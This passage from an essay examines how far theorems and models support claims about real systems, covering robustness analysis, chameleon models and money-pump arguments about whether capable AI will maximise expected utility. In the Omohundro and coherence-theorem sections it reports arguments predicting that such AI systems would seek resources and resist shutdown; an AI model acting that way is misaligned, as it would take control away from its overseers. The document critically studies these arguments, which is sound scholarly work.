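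This classification depends on judgement, as it did with the warehouse robot. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that modellers can read any failure either as a fault in the model or as a hint of a new cause. They suggest asking whether the assumption could describe anything real. An assumption that grain costs money to ship passes this test, but an assumption that the cargo melts doesn't.

Agreement between the results is also weak evidence if the replacement assumptions distort the model in the same way as the originals. Kuorikoski and colleagues therefore require the original and replacement assumptions to be independent, meaning that the modeller has no reason to think that if one causes a certain error, the other will too.

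### Whether comparing models can tell us about the world

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that Levins seemed to be offering a way to confirm claims without evidence. If we know that at least one model in a group is true, then whatever they all imply is true. But modellers usually know that all their models are false, or don't know whether any is true. In those cases a result the models agree on isn't guaranteed to be true, and the agreement may only reflect something the models have in common. Their example was biological models in which natural selection is the only force acting on a population, all of which imply that the population is infinite, though no real population is.

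Levins (1993) answered in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that a model isn't simply true or false, because some of its parts may be true while others aren't. Several models can share a common core, C, and differ in their other parts, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C together with each V implies the result, and the Vs cover every admissible possibility, then C alone implies it. If the Vs don't cover every possibility, we can be more confident the more they cover. Biologists use observation to choose the core and to test what follows from it.

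Sometimes one proof can cover a whole range of assumptions. Suppose each predator's catch is any increasing function of the number of prey. At equilibrium, the births that this catch supports must balance the predators' death rate, so a higher death rate requires more prey, whatever the function's shape. Räz (2016), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, argues that such results turn the supposedly independent predator-prey models into one general model. For a theorem about agents, one general proof is likewise better than several special cases, but it doesn't show that a real system satisfies the theorem's remaining premises.

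Sugden raised a similar doubt in the paper where he introduced credible worlds. He argued that robustness analysis compares models with other models, so it can't justify the inductive step from models to the real economy. Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that we learn only about models from it. But we usually trust some of a model's assumptions more than others. If we learn that a result doesn't depend on the ones we distrust, we have reason to trust it more, even without new data.

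This reply seems right, but as Sugden argues, someone still has to judge that the real economy is like the models. Robustness analysis can reduce the number of ways in which it has to be like them. If industry concentrates in the models under several kinds of transport cost, we only have to ask whether real goods are costly to move, not whether the costs resemble melting ice.

In 2011 the philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova concluded that robustness analysis "is best regarded as a method of discovery rather than confirmation". They argued that economists and ecologists never remove all their false assumptions, and that as long as some remain, nobody can claim that the models describe a real cause. One of their examples was a model of how forests change, whose author had checked that his result didn't depend on dead trees being replaced immediately but hadn't tested his other false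 assumptions. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also doubted that the models are independent, since modellers draw their assumptions from a standard toolbox and often choose them because they give the desired result. On their view, a robust theorem is a template that suggests some feature might cause some behaviour, and investigators have to complete it with facts about a particular case.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, replied that no model could meet the demand to remove every false assumption. By that standard, a model with a slightly wrong gravitational constant wouldn't describe gravity at all. They thought that a community of modellers would try more varied assumptions than one person, partly because economists gain from showing that a rival's result is fragile. But they conceded that robustness analysis is not a test against data, that it is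 worthless unless the core assumptions are reasonably realistic, and that it won't help if everyone in a field relies on a core that they never question.

After these concessions, how much the models differ matters more than the disagreement about the word "confirmation". The forest model is weak support on either view because its author varied only one assumption.

### Bathroom scales

The idea that agreement is evidence often comes from thinking about instruments. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, imagines stepping on several scales from different manufacturers, all of which read 300 pounds. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all wrong by the same amount, so she should conclude that she weighs 300 pounds. Her weight explains the agreement because it causes the readings.

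Nothing similar connects the world to the results of models. Even if a general poison does increase prey in lakes, that fact doesn't cause a set of equations to imply it. So the truth of the conclusion doesn't explain why the models agree. Harris adds that "the result depends on the core" can be a statement about the models or about the world, and that a modeller who infers the second from the first has assumed what robustness analysis was supposed to show.

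She then examines whether the models' results are independent in the way the defence needs. Learning that one scale shows your true weight doesn't make you more confident that the next one will, because you already expected scales to show it. Now suppose we know that a poison increases prey in a real lake, but not why. Learning that one predator-prey model implies the increase does make us more confident that a second model with the same core will imply it too. So the models' results aren't independent in the way that the scales' readings are.

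Harris also considers a more plausible version, in which we already know that the core causes the result in the real world. We would then expect both models to give the result, and learning about one might not change what we expect of the other. She argues that this version also fails in most cases, because models usually share many tractability assumptions as well as the core. The simulations of individual animals might be an exception because they change so much at once, but few comparisons in science do.

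Harris's criticism defeats the analogy between models and instruments, so we shouldn't count each model that gives the same result as independent evidence for it. But comparing models can still show that a result doesn't depend on a particular assumption. If Krugman's result follows under two different assumptions about transport costs, neither assumption is necessary for it. A critic who objects that iceberg transport costs are unrealistic then has to explain why real costs would behave differently from both.

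In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen tries to defend robustness analysis as a way to learn which assumptions a result depends on. Each time a modeller derives the result without some assumption, she should become more confident that it depends on the remaining ones. Real modellers can learn this way because, unlike an ideal reasoner, they don't already know everything that follows from every set of assumptions. Lehtinen accepts that this gain isn't empirical on its own. It becomes relevant to evidence when, for instance, a tested result and an untested prediction turn out to depend on the same core assumptions. He also warns that modellers learn almost nothing by changing an assumption they already expected to be irrelevant.

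In *The Unity of Robustness*, Dethier disputes the contrast between models and experiments, arguing that exactly the same factors determine how strongly agreement confirms a result in both cases. But scales with a common fault can also agree on a wrong weight, so on either view we have to look at what the agreeing models share.

### What a shared assumption does to agreement

All three models in the table above assume that predators don't interfere with each other. If they instead fight over territory, so that each predator adds 0.2 to the death rate of all of them, the result changes. In the original equations there are still 10 predators without the poison, but their death rate is now 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and it takes 50 prey to sustain them. With the poison there are 8 predators, whose death rate is 0.7 + 1.6 = 2.3, and they need only 46 prey. The poison now reduces both species. It adds 0.2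 to the predators' death rate directly, but it also leaves fewer predators to fight each other, which lowers the rate by 0.4.

The reversal occurs only when rivalry is strong, above 0.1 per predator with these numbers. This fits Lehtinen's remark that the principle is somewhat robust to changes in this assumption. But a modeller could have tried dozens of formulas for the prey's growth or the predators' appetite without finding the reversal.

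Levins had already traced an agreement between two models to an unintended assumption they shared. Both implied that a species that multiplies quickly will have a smaller average population. But in both, a high growth rate also made the population crash faster when it was too large, an effect nobody had meant "growth rate" to include. Adding some outside predation can reverse the result. If predators remove a fifth of a population per unit of time and the carrying capacity is 100, the population settles at 60 when its growth rate is 0.5 and at 80 when its growth rate is 1.

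Rivalry between predators is a real factor that the models left out, so Kuorikoski and colleagues would call its absence a Galilean assumption and wouldn't count the reversal as damaging. That is reasonable for an ecologist studying causes, since the reversal has revealed one, but it is less helpful to a farmer about to spray a field. Harris makes a related point about models in which predators have unlimited appetites. A principle that held only for such predators wouldn't be about real ones, even if we called the assumption Galilean.

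Suppose several theorems predict some behaviour in AI systems, and all of them rely on the same assumption, which we think has a 30% chance of being true of real systems. If the assumption is false, we think the behaviour still has a 10% chance of occurring. Even if the theorems guarantee the behaviour whenever the assumption holds, the behaviour's probability is only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, or 37%. Ten more theorems with the same assumption would leave it at 37%, but an experiment that raised the assumption's probability from 30% to 80% would raise the behaviour's probability to 82%.

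So before treating agreement among theorems as evidence, we should list the assumptions they share and deal with each according to its role.

| Role of the assumption | What to do with it | What to conclude if the result fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Replace it with others that distort the model in different ways, starting with the ones most likely to matter | The result may be an artefact of the mathematics |
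| Galilean | Put the missing factor back, at a realistic strength | The factor matters, and the claim covers only systems where it is weak or absent |
| Substantial | Keep it in every version and look for evidence that the real system satisfies it | The result needs this assumption, so the theorem gives no support where it is false |

If two theorems reach expected utility by different routes but both assume that the agent can compare any two options, their agreement is no evidence about an agent that can't. Two theorems that both describe the best possible policy have the same weakness as Levins's first two models, because training may not find that policy. One remedy, suggested by his third model, is to derive the result again from a description of the process that produces the agent. The later theorems about power-seeking partly address the problem, since they no longer require the agent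 to choose optimally.

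## Telling an informative theorem from one that restates its premises

The complaint that a theorem about agents has its conclusion already in its premises is, in one sense, true of every theorem. A valid argument's conclusion holds in every situation where its premises hold, so it can't rule out anything the premises left open. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is informative only if it rules something out. The philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap turned this into a measure, on which a statement's information is the set of possible worlds where it is false. By that measure, no valid argument adds information to its premises. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel described the difficulty as a paradox, in which a conclusion must stay within the premises to follow from them, but then seems useless. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction", since mathematics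 plainly does teach us things.

### What a proof can teach

Hintikka distinguished the information that we possess and can use from the information that is only potentially available to us. Suppose we know that in a warehouse either the charger is on or the robot is idle, and that either the charger is off or the robot is idle. It follows that the robot is idle. To prove it, we first suppose that the charger is on, in which case the second statement implies that the robot is idle. We then suppose that the charger is off, in which case the first statement implies the same. D'Agostino (2014), in *Analytic Inference and the Informational Meaning of the Logical Operators*, calls such suppositions "virtual information", because we don't possess them and the premises don't contain them. He suggests measuring how hard an argument is for a reasoner by how deeply the suppositions have to be nested.

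Hintikka's measure counted only some arguments as informative, all of them involving words like "all" and "some". *The Scandal of Deduction* (2008), a detailed reconstruction of his work, concludes that he identified a real problem but that his measure doesn't solve it. D'Agostino objects that arguments built only from "and", "or" and "not" can be informative too. With 100 basic statements, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of true and false, and nobody knows a method that avoids an impractically long search in every case. Someone who can't carry out the search learns something from a proof.

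The Lotka-Volterra equations for predators and prey imply that a poison that kills both species can increase the average number of prey, but few people would guess this from reading the equations. A proof can also expose a conflict in what we believe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a theorem's premises are all true of some AI system, and a 20% chance that its conclusion is. Since the conclusion holds whenever the premises do, she has to raise the second figure or lower the first, but the proof doesn't determine which.

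The complaint that a theorem "restates its premises" is therefore fair only when one premise or definition already contains the interesting part of the conclusion, so that anyone who understood the terms would find that premise as doubtful as the conclusion. The rest of the proof may be long and difficult, but it gives a doubter no new reason to accept the conclusion.

### Choosing assumptions to get a result

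An ingenious modeller can often start from a conclusion and look for assumptions that imply it. Pfleiderer (2014), in *Camaleones*, an essay on the misuse of models in finance, compares this to an empirical researcher who keeps only the data that support a favoured result. He doesn't object to working backwards as such. In 1958, Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller identified conditions under which it makes no difference whether a firm borrows or sells shares to raise money. Few people think real firms meet those conditions, but the theorem shows where to look for reasons the choice matters.

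His main example is *Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks*, a 2012 paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz. Leverage is reliance on borrowed money, which for a bank includes its customers' deposits. The paper's model leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and misconduct by managers. In it, depositors accept a lower return than other investors because they value being able to withdraw at any time. In the main version, the bank's assets carry no risk, and the bank's gain is proportional to the share of assets that deposits fund.

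An example with invented figures shows how directly the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Let x be the share of a bank's assets funded by deposits, and suppose that for every $100 of assets the bank gains 0.5x dollars a year from cheap deposits. The gain is largest when x is 1, so the bank should use nothing but deposits. Now suppose the assets are risky, so that heavy borrowing makes failure more likely, and that this costs the bank an average of 0.5x² dollars a year. The net gain is then 0.5x − 0.5x², which is largest when x is one half. The extreme result came from leaving out a cost that grows with borrowing. *Bank Leverage, Welfare, and Regulation* makes the same criticism of this group of models, arguing that their conclusion "depends critically on special and unrealistic assumptions".

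Pfleiderer parodies the argument with an imaginary paper on why people should drink alcohol all day, whose model leaves out liver disease and drunk driving. The parody is a little unfair. The banking paper's abstract specifies "idealized conditions", and the paper is partly an argument against using Modigliani and Miller's theorem as a benchmark for banks. A model in which deposits are useful is a reasonable answer to a benchmark that ignores their usefulness. But the abstract also offers the result as an explanation for 150 years of rising bank leverage, and in 2013 *The Economist* reported the result as though it applied to real banks.

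Pfleiderer calls a model a *chameleon* when people use it to make claims about the world but defend it as a mere exercise once someone questions its assumptions. He blames the people who use models this way, who may not be the ones who built them. He thinks anyone applying a model should first filter it by asking whether its assumptions fit what we already know and whether it omits anything crucial.

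He applies the filter to a theory by Douglas Diamond and Raghuram Rajan, in which short-term debt keeps bank managers honest. If a manager threatened to stop work unless he was paid more, depositors would rush to withdraw their money, and the bank would collapse. Other economists have cited this as an argument against making banks rely less on debt. But the theory's problem is visible without a statistical study. In 2012 JP Morgan lost about $6.2 billion on bad trades and its creditors did not panic, so the threat of a run would not have stopped its chief executive from demanding a bonus of the same size. Something else must have stopped him, and the theory doesn't identify it.

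### Assumptions that a model cannot do without

Modellers can make a conclusion depend on doubtful assumptions even when they don't want any particular result. Cartwright (2007), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, defends Galilean assumptions in economics, comparing them to the smooth plane Galileo used to minimise friction when he rolled balls.

Economists have few general principles to reason from. A physicist can derive a planet's elliptical orbit around the sun from Newton's laws of motion and his law of gravity. An economist studying how people lose skills while they are out of work, and whether this leads to more unemployment later, has no such laws. To derive anything, she has to specify how long workers live, how firms find them and how the two sides settle wages. These details help determine what effect the loss of skills has, rather than shielding that effect from interference.

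*If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?* (Cartwright 2009) argues that such details of a model are "intensely relevant to the conclusion", which makes any inference from the model to a real economy unreliable. Her argument also counts against Sugden's credible worlds, since we know the model differs from the world in ways that affect the result.

Similarly, theorists of agency have no established laws about what trained systems do, so they specify the states, the number of rounds and the available actions. As in the warehouse robot example, these details can determine the result.

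### Judging models by their predictions

Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that we should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. He wrote that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player calculates the angles with complicated formulas, even though the player doesn't. He also wrote that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Philosophers still disagree about what he meant. Mäki, in *Rereading and rewriting F53 as a realist statement*, finds the essay so ambiguous and inconsistent that readers can assemble several positions from it.

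Pfleiderer accepts the modest version, that no model is completely realistic and a model shouldn't be rejected for that alone. To argue against the literal version, he imagines a model that predicts inflation from the average height of the previous year's male Oscar winners. With enough models this absurd, some will fit the record by chance. If 1,000 of them each have an even chance of predicting whether inflation will rise or fall in a given year, about four will be right eight years running. We would still reject those four because we know how prices are set, which means we do judge models by their assumptions.

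He also thinks that Friedman's example works for special reasons. A player who takes 100 shots an hour for 10,000 hours gets immediate feedback on a million attempts, and everyone knows what he is trying to do. AI systems also get a lot of feedback on the tasks developers train them on, which gives some support to treating a system as if it were optimising on those tasks. That support is much weaker when the situation is unlike training, or when nobody knows what the system has learned to pursue.

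Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that economists should test doubtful models rigorously wherever possible rather than filter them out in advance. Minford and other colleagues have used a method called indirect inference to do this. In *Testing a Model of the UK by the Method of Indirect Inference*, Meenagh, Minford and Theodoridis applied it to a forecasting model of the British economy. They summarised the real data with a simple statistical description and checked whether it fell within the range the model implied. They tried several descriptions and kept two as adequate. The model failed the test under one and narrowly passed under the other.

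That split verdict illustrates a wider problem, which is that a wrong model can give different estimates depending on what it is fitted to. Suppose a model of waiting times has one adjustable number, which has to equal both the average wait and the standard deviation, a measure of how much waits vary. In the data, the average is 20 minutes and the standard deviation is 40. Fitting the model to the average gives an estimate of 20, and fitting it to the standard deviation gives 40. Andrews and Sanders (2026) prove in *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* that when a model is wrong, a researcher who knows how the data are distributed can, under fairly general conditions, get any estimate at all by choosing what to match. So a good fit is weak evidence if the modeller was free to choose what to fit.

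Even so, Hatcher and Minford's advice suits AI research better than it suits banking. Pfleiderer relies on his filter because economists can rarely run a decisive experiment, whereas AI researchers can train many systems, change one factor at a time and see what happens. But nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so readers judging claims about future systems have to learn as much as they can from the mathematics, by checking how the theorem reaches its conclusion and how substantial that conclusion is.

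### Six questions to ask about a theorem

Each of the following questions has a source in the literature, but no author mentioned here proposes the whole list. The examples use the warehouse robot, which works for three rounds and completes a delivery half the time when its battery is low.

1. *Does the conclusion rule out any behaviour?* This is Popper's test. Cartwright, in *Economics as a Science*, quotes his remark that friends of his admired Marx, Freud and Adler because their theories seemed to explain practically everything. "The robot recharges when it has sufficient reason to" fits anything the robot might do. "The robot never delivers on a low battery" is false if it does so once.

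2. *Does a definition or a single premise already contain the conclusion?* The question comes from Pfleiderer's account of working backwards, and Shimi raised the same worry about selection theorems. If "competent" means "never lets its battery die", then competent robots look after their batteries by definition. Deriving the same behaviour from a reward for deliveries would be informative.

3. *Which assumption does the work when we vary each in turn?* Kuorikoski and colleagues recommend this procedure, and Cartwright's argument shows why a modeller should apply it to details that look like scenery. In the robot's case, the chance of success on a low battery does some of the work, and the colour of the parcels does none.

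4. *Does the result survive redescription?* In 1921, John Maynard Keynes objected to the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we know of no reason to favour one, because the answer depends on how we divide them up. If we pick the robot's final state at random from charged, low and dead, it is dead one time in three. If we count a dead robot in each of nine aisles as a separate state, it is dead nine times in eleven.

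5. *Does the conclusion weaken gradually when the premises hold only approximately?* The physicist Pierre Duhem held that a deduction is useless to physicists unless someone also proves that its conclusion stays roughly true when its premises are only roughly true. Fletcher (2020), in *The Principle of Stability*, develops this into a general condition: we may infer that the world has some property of a model only if all sufficiently similar models have it too. A robot with no regret always recharges in the second round, and one with a regret of 0.025 does so at least 90% of the time. If the chance of success on a low battery is 0.6, the same regret guarantees only 37.5%.

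6. *Does the formal conclusion match the claim that people draw from it?* Pfleiderer describes how "Q shows that X, given certain assumptions" becomes "Q shows that X" as others cite it. "The robot recharges in the second round" is a weaker claim than "the robot wants to survive".

The percentages in the fifth question come from comparing the robot's choices after its first delivery. Recharging and then delivering brings in one parcel, while delivering twice brings in 0.75 on average. A robot that skips recharging with probability q therefore has a regret of 0.25q, so a regret of 0.025 allows q to be at most 0.1. If the chance of success is 0.6, delivering twice brings in 0.96 on average, so skipping the recharge loses only 0.04 and q can be as high as 0.625. Both versions pass Duhem's test, because the conclusion weakens smoothly as regret grows, but the second guarantee is too weak to be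 much use unless the robot is very nearly perfect.

A theorem can do well on all six questions and still not apply to a real system, because the questions don't cover whether its premises are true of that system. Doing badly on one question limits what a theorem can support but doesn't make it worthless. Akerlof's market does badly on the third question because the result depends on one convenient number, yet it still shows that unequal information can be enough to stop trade. A result that depends on how we describe the outcomes may still be usable if we have independent reasons to prefer one description.

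Duhem's example of a useless deduction later proved useful. In 1898, Jacques Hadamard calculated the paths of a particle sliding without friction on a surface shaped like a bull's head, with ears and horns that extend forever. An arbitrarily small change in the particle's starting position or speed can determine whether it stays in a limited region or eventually escapes to infinity. Duhem concluded that no physicist could use the calculation to predict which would happen. But Fletcher describes Hadamard's work as a precursor of the modern theory of dynamical systems, in which mathematicians study, among other things, which features of a system's motion persist when its laws change slightly.

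## Money pumps and the assumption that all options can be compared

Several writers on AI safety have argued that capable AI systems will choose as if they were maximising expected utility, because a system that doesn't can lose things it values and get nothing in return. The argument combines a theorem from the 1940s with a story about someone who trades in circles. Most of the dispute is about one premise of the theorem, completeness, which requires that the agent can compare any two options.

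### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied an agent that chooses between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. Their theorem has four axioms. The first two, *completeness* and *transitivity*, are the conditions that let us number the outcomes on a finite list, now applied to lotteries. The other two are:

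- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

We can give each outcome a utility so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms.

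Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in the mountains to one at the beach, and the beach to staying at home. We offer it a choice between the beach for certain and a gamble that gives the mountains with probability p and home otherwise. By continuity, some of these gambles are better than the beach and some are worse. By completeness, the agent can compare the beach with all of them, and there is a single p, say 0.7, at which it is indifferent. We give the mountains a utility of 1, home 0 and the beach 0.7. To value a coin toss between the beach and home, we use independence to replace the beach with the equally good gamble. This gives a 35% chance of the mountains, which matches the coin toss's expected utility of 0.35. We can reduce every other lottery to a chance of the mountains in the same way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

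Without completeness, there may be no single p. The agent might prefer the beach when p is below 0.5, prefer the gamble when p is above 0.8, and be unable to rank them in between. We can then describe the agent with a set of utility functions, one for each value of the beach from 0.5 to 0.8, and say that it prefers one lottery to another when all the functions agree. The coin toss is worth between 0.25 and 0.4, so the agent prefers it to a 20% chance of the mountains but can't rank it against a 30% chance. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, proved a more general result of this kind, which also covers agents whose probabilities we have to infer from their preferences.

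### Trading in circles

None of the axioms mentions losing anything. Money pumps are supposed to explain why an agent should satisfy them.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader charges it $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. The agent now has A again and $3 less. After ten such rounds, it has lost $30.

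This agent considers each offer as if it were the last. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that an agent with the same preferences can escape the money pump if it looks ahead. If it knows there will be three offers, it can see that accepting the second will lead it to accept the third and end up with A at a loss. It therefore stops after the first swap and keeps C.

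Gustafsson describes another scheme that takes money from even this agent. The trader first offers to go away for a payment of 1. If the agent refuses, he offers B for A at no charge, and if it refuses that, he offers C for A. The agent would accept the last offer, so at the second offer it is choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first offer it is therefore choosing between paying 1 to keep A and ending up with B. If it prefers A to B by a wide enough margin, it pays, even though it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

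### The prediction about AI

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design from von Neumann's economics, and that self-improvement would give them four natural drives, towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He presented his version of the expected utility theorem as "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), describing the various theorems as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure".

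The first premise of their argument is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. The second is that sufficiently capable AI systems won't pursue dominated strategies. Other agents could notice a system's weakness and take its money, and the system or its developers would have reason to fix the weakness. The conclusion is that such systems will maximise expected utility, or at least behave as if they did. Writers usually add that such a system will probably seek resources and resist shutdown.

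In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejected the first premise. He examined the theorems people had cited for it and found that none establishes it.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't support the first premise |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Agents that satisfy certain axioms maximise expected utility | Completeness is among the axioms, and none of the axioms concerns avoidable losses |
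| Dutch book arguments | Agents can avoid bets that guarantee a loss only if their degrees of belief follow the rules of probability | They restrict beliefs and leave preferences open |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| The complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that exclude no possibility | It applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive |

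Thornley also found that Omohundro's derivation overlooks completeness. Omohundro assumed that an agent without cyclic preferences can rank all options in a single order, but an agent can avoid cycles by having no view about how some pairs of options compare.

### An agent that cannot rank the egg and the album

Completeness is a substantive assumption, even though an agent that has to choose will choose something. There are two ways to lack a preference, and completeness allows only one of them, indifference. Thornley distinguishes the two by slightly improving one of the options. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may have no preference even after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*.

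Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. You prefer A+ to A but can't rank B against either. If you were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would make you prefer A+ to B. You don't, so your preferences have a gap between A and B. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) identifies exactly which conditions of rationality this kind of test relies on, and concludes that the gaps it reveals need not prevent anyone from choosing rationally.

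A trader can now try to exploit the gap. You have A+. He offers B for it, and since you don't prefer A+ to B, you might accept. He then offers A for B, and you might accept again. You end up with just the egg when you could have kept the egg and a dollar.

Thornley proposes a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Once you have swapped A+ for B, you may not take A, because it is worse than A+. You keep the album and have lost nothing by your own standards. You also don't act against any preference, because you never preferred A to B.

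If your strict preferences are transitive and you know what offers are coming, the rule never makes you act against a preference. Suppose you turned down Z and now have to choose between X and Y. The rule could only conflict with your preferences if it excluded X for being worse than Z while you preferred X to Y. By transitivity, Y would then be worse than Z too. Since you saw both options coming, you would not have turned down Z. If you didn't see them coming, your loss might be due to ignorance rather than your preferences.

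A critic responded in the comments on the essay with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap between possible worlds and can't be led through a cycle of swaps at a net cost. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first, since otherwise it would lose money on the cycle. The critic concluded that coherence theorems do exist. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but replied that it only excludes cycles. The critic accepted that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, which requires that avoiding dominated strategies be the only premise, but thought the definition odd, because anyone who puts a theorem into English leaves out some premises and because Yudkowsky had used the term more loosely, for any result that links some kind of avoidable loss to some kind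 of consistency.

The critic is probably right about how people used the term, but the prediction about AI needs a theorem in Thornley's strict sense. The critic's theorem assumes that the agent has a price for every swap. Such an agent can compare all options, so the theorem assumes completeness.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that the trader's scheme with the egg is a poor one, because you might keep the album. In his book he constructs another that he thinks you would be irrational to resist. In a version with dollars, you start with the egg, know all the offers in advance, and can accept only one of them:

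1. Pay $1 to keep the egg, and the trader leaves.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg, and the trader leaves.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If you refuse all four offers, you keep the egg for nothing. Suppose a few dollars don't affect whether you can rank the egg and the album. At the fourth offer, you might reasonably accept or refuse. Looking ahead from the third, refusing could lead to the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, and couldn't lead to anything better than the album. So you should take the album. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and you might choose either. At the first offer, refusing could leave you with the egg minus $2 and can't lead to anything you prefer to the egg minus $1. So you should pay the $1.

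The argument needs ten premises. One is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. Another is that gaps are symmetrical, so if adding a small cost to the egg leaves the gap in place, adding a small cost to the album does too. A third is that if preferences would force you to be irrational in any possible situation, however unlikely, they are irrational in every situation.

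The most important premise is *decision-tree separability*, which implies that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead. The album minus $1 is therefore acceptable at the fourth offer, even though you have just turned down a chance to get the album without paying. Under Thornley's rule it isn't acceptable, so you would refuse all four offers and keep the egg without ever acting against a preference. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises the same objection to the money pump against cyclic preferences, where a planner could consider the whole series of offers before accepting any.

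Gustafsson considers the rule that you should follow your plan unless you prefer not to, which is similar to Thornley's. He grants that this rule would defeat his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality requires it. The free album is no longer available by the fourth offer, and he thinks that having turned it down gives you no reason to refuse the album minus $1.

He may be right about rationality, but the prediction about AI concerns what systems will do. A system that reliably follows the rule keeps the egg whether or not a philosopher can show that rationality requires the rule. Developers can build a system that remembers what it has turned down.

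His money pumps for transitivity and independence also assume completeness, as does his argument for continuity. Without completeness, he can establish only the weaker claim that no cycle of preferences and indifferences may contain a strict preference. His earlier paper *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* argued that the money pump for transitivity fails if preferences can be incomplete.

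### Incomplete preferences that nobody can exploit

Thornley's rule applies to agents that know exactly what will happen. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argued that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, reversing a view Wentworth had published four years earlier. An example with uncertainty shows how this can happen.

Suppose a delivery system wants to save both time and fuel but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. A coin toss decides which of two offers it gets. On heads, it can save 2 hours by burning 1 extra litre. On tails, it can save 2 litres by taking 1 extra hour. It can't rank either offer against carrying on as before, so it might refuse both. But accepting whichever offer it gets would save half an hour and half a litre on average, compared with refusing both.

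The example also shows a drawback of incomplete preferences that doesn't involve a trader. Before the toss, the system prefers accepting both offers to carrying on as before, yet it doesn't prefer either possible result to carrying on as before. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options can't both satisfy independence and avoid this pattern. The conflict doesn't arise with complete preferences.

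The system can still avoid the loss if it compares whole plans before the coin lands. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns this idea into a general rule. At each point, the agent finds the available plans that are acceptable by its present preferences. From those, it picks any plan that no other acceptable plan beat at an earlier point. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never chooses a plan that is worse by its own preferences than another available plan. The proofs require that no cycle in the agent's preferences contains a strict preference, but they don't require the preferences to be complete. The result also holds under uncertainty if either the agent works backward from the end, as Gustafsson's agents do, or the chances of events don't depend on what the agent plans to do after them.

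Petersen described a kind of agent that avoids such losses despite having incomplete preferences, which is enough to refute the claim that avoiding them requires completeness. It is harder to establish whether such an agent's preferences stay incomplete in practice. Once the delivery system has decided to accept both offers, it behaves as if an hour and a litre were worth the same. Petersen uses the term *trammelling* for the worry that many such decisions would gradually fill in all the gaps in an agent's preferences.

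Petersen, working partly with Eric Chen, replies by distinguishing what an agent does from what its preferences require. A mule that can't compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them. Once it sets off we can predict where it will end up, but its preferences equally allowed it to go the other way. For agents that meet options they had never imagined, Petersen proved that gaps in their preferences can fill in only up to a permanent limit, which depends on how many options the agent can't compare with one another. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal redefines the problem and "just frontloads all the trammelling" to the moment when the agent picks its plan.

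The commenter has a point if we only want to predict the agent after it has chosen, since it may then act just like an agent with complete preferences. But completeness was supposed to let us predict in advance which trade-offs the agent would make, and the rule doesn't determine them.

### Whether exploitation would change an AI system

The second premise, that capable systems won't pursue dominated strategies, is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a company has three directors who decide by majority vote. One ranks three projects X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the board has the cycle that makes a money pump possible. Many companies decide by majority vote and survive fierce competition, presumably because few outsiders can make the right offers in the right order.

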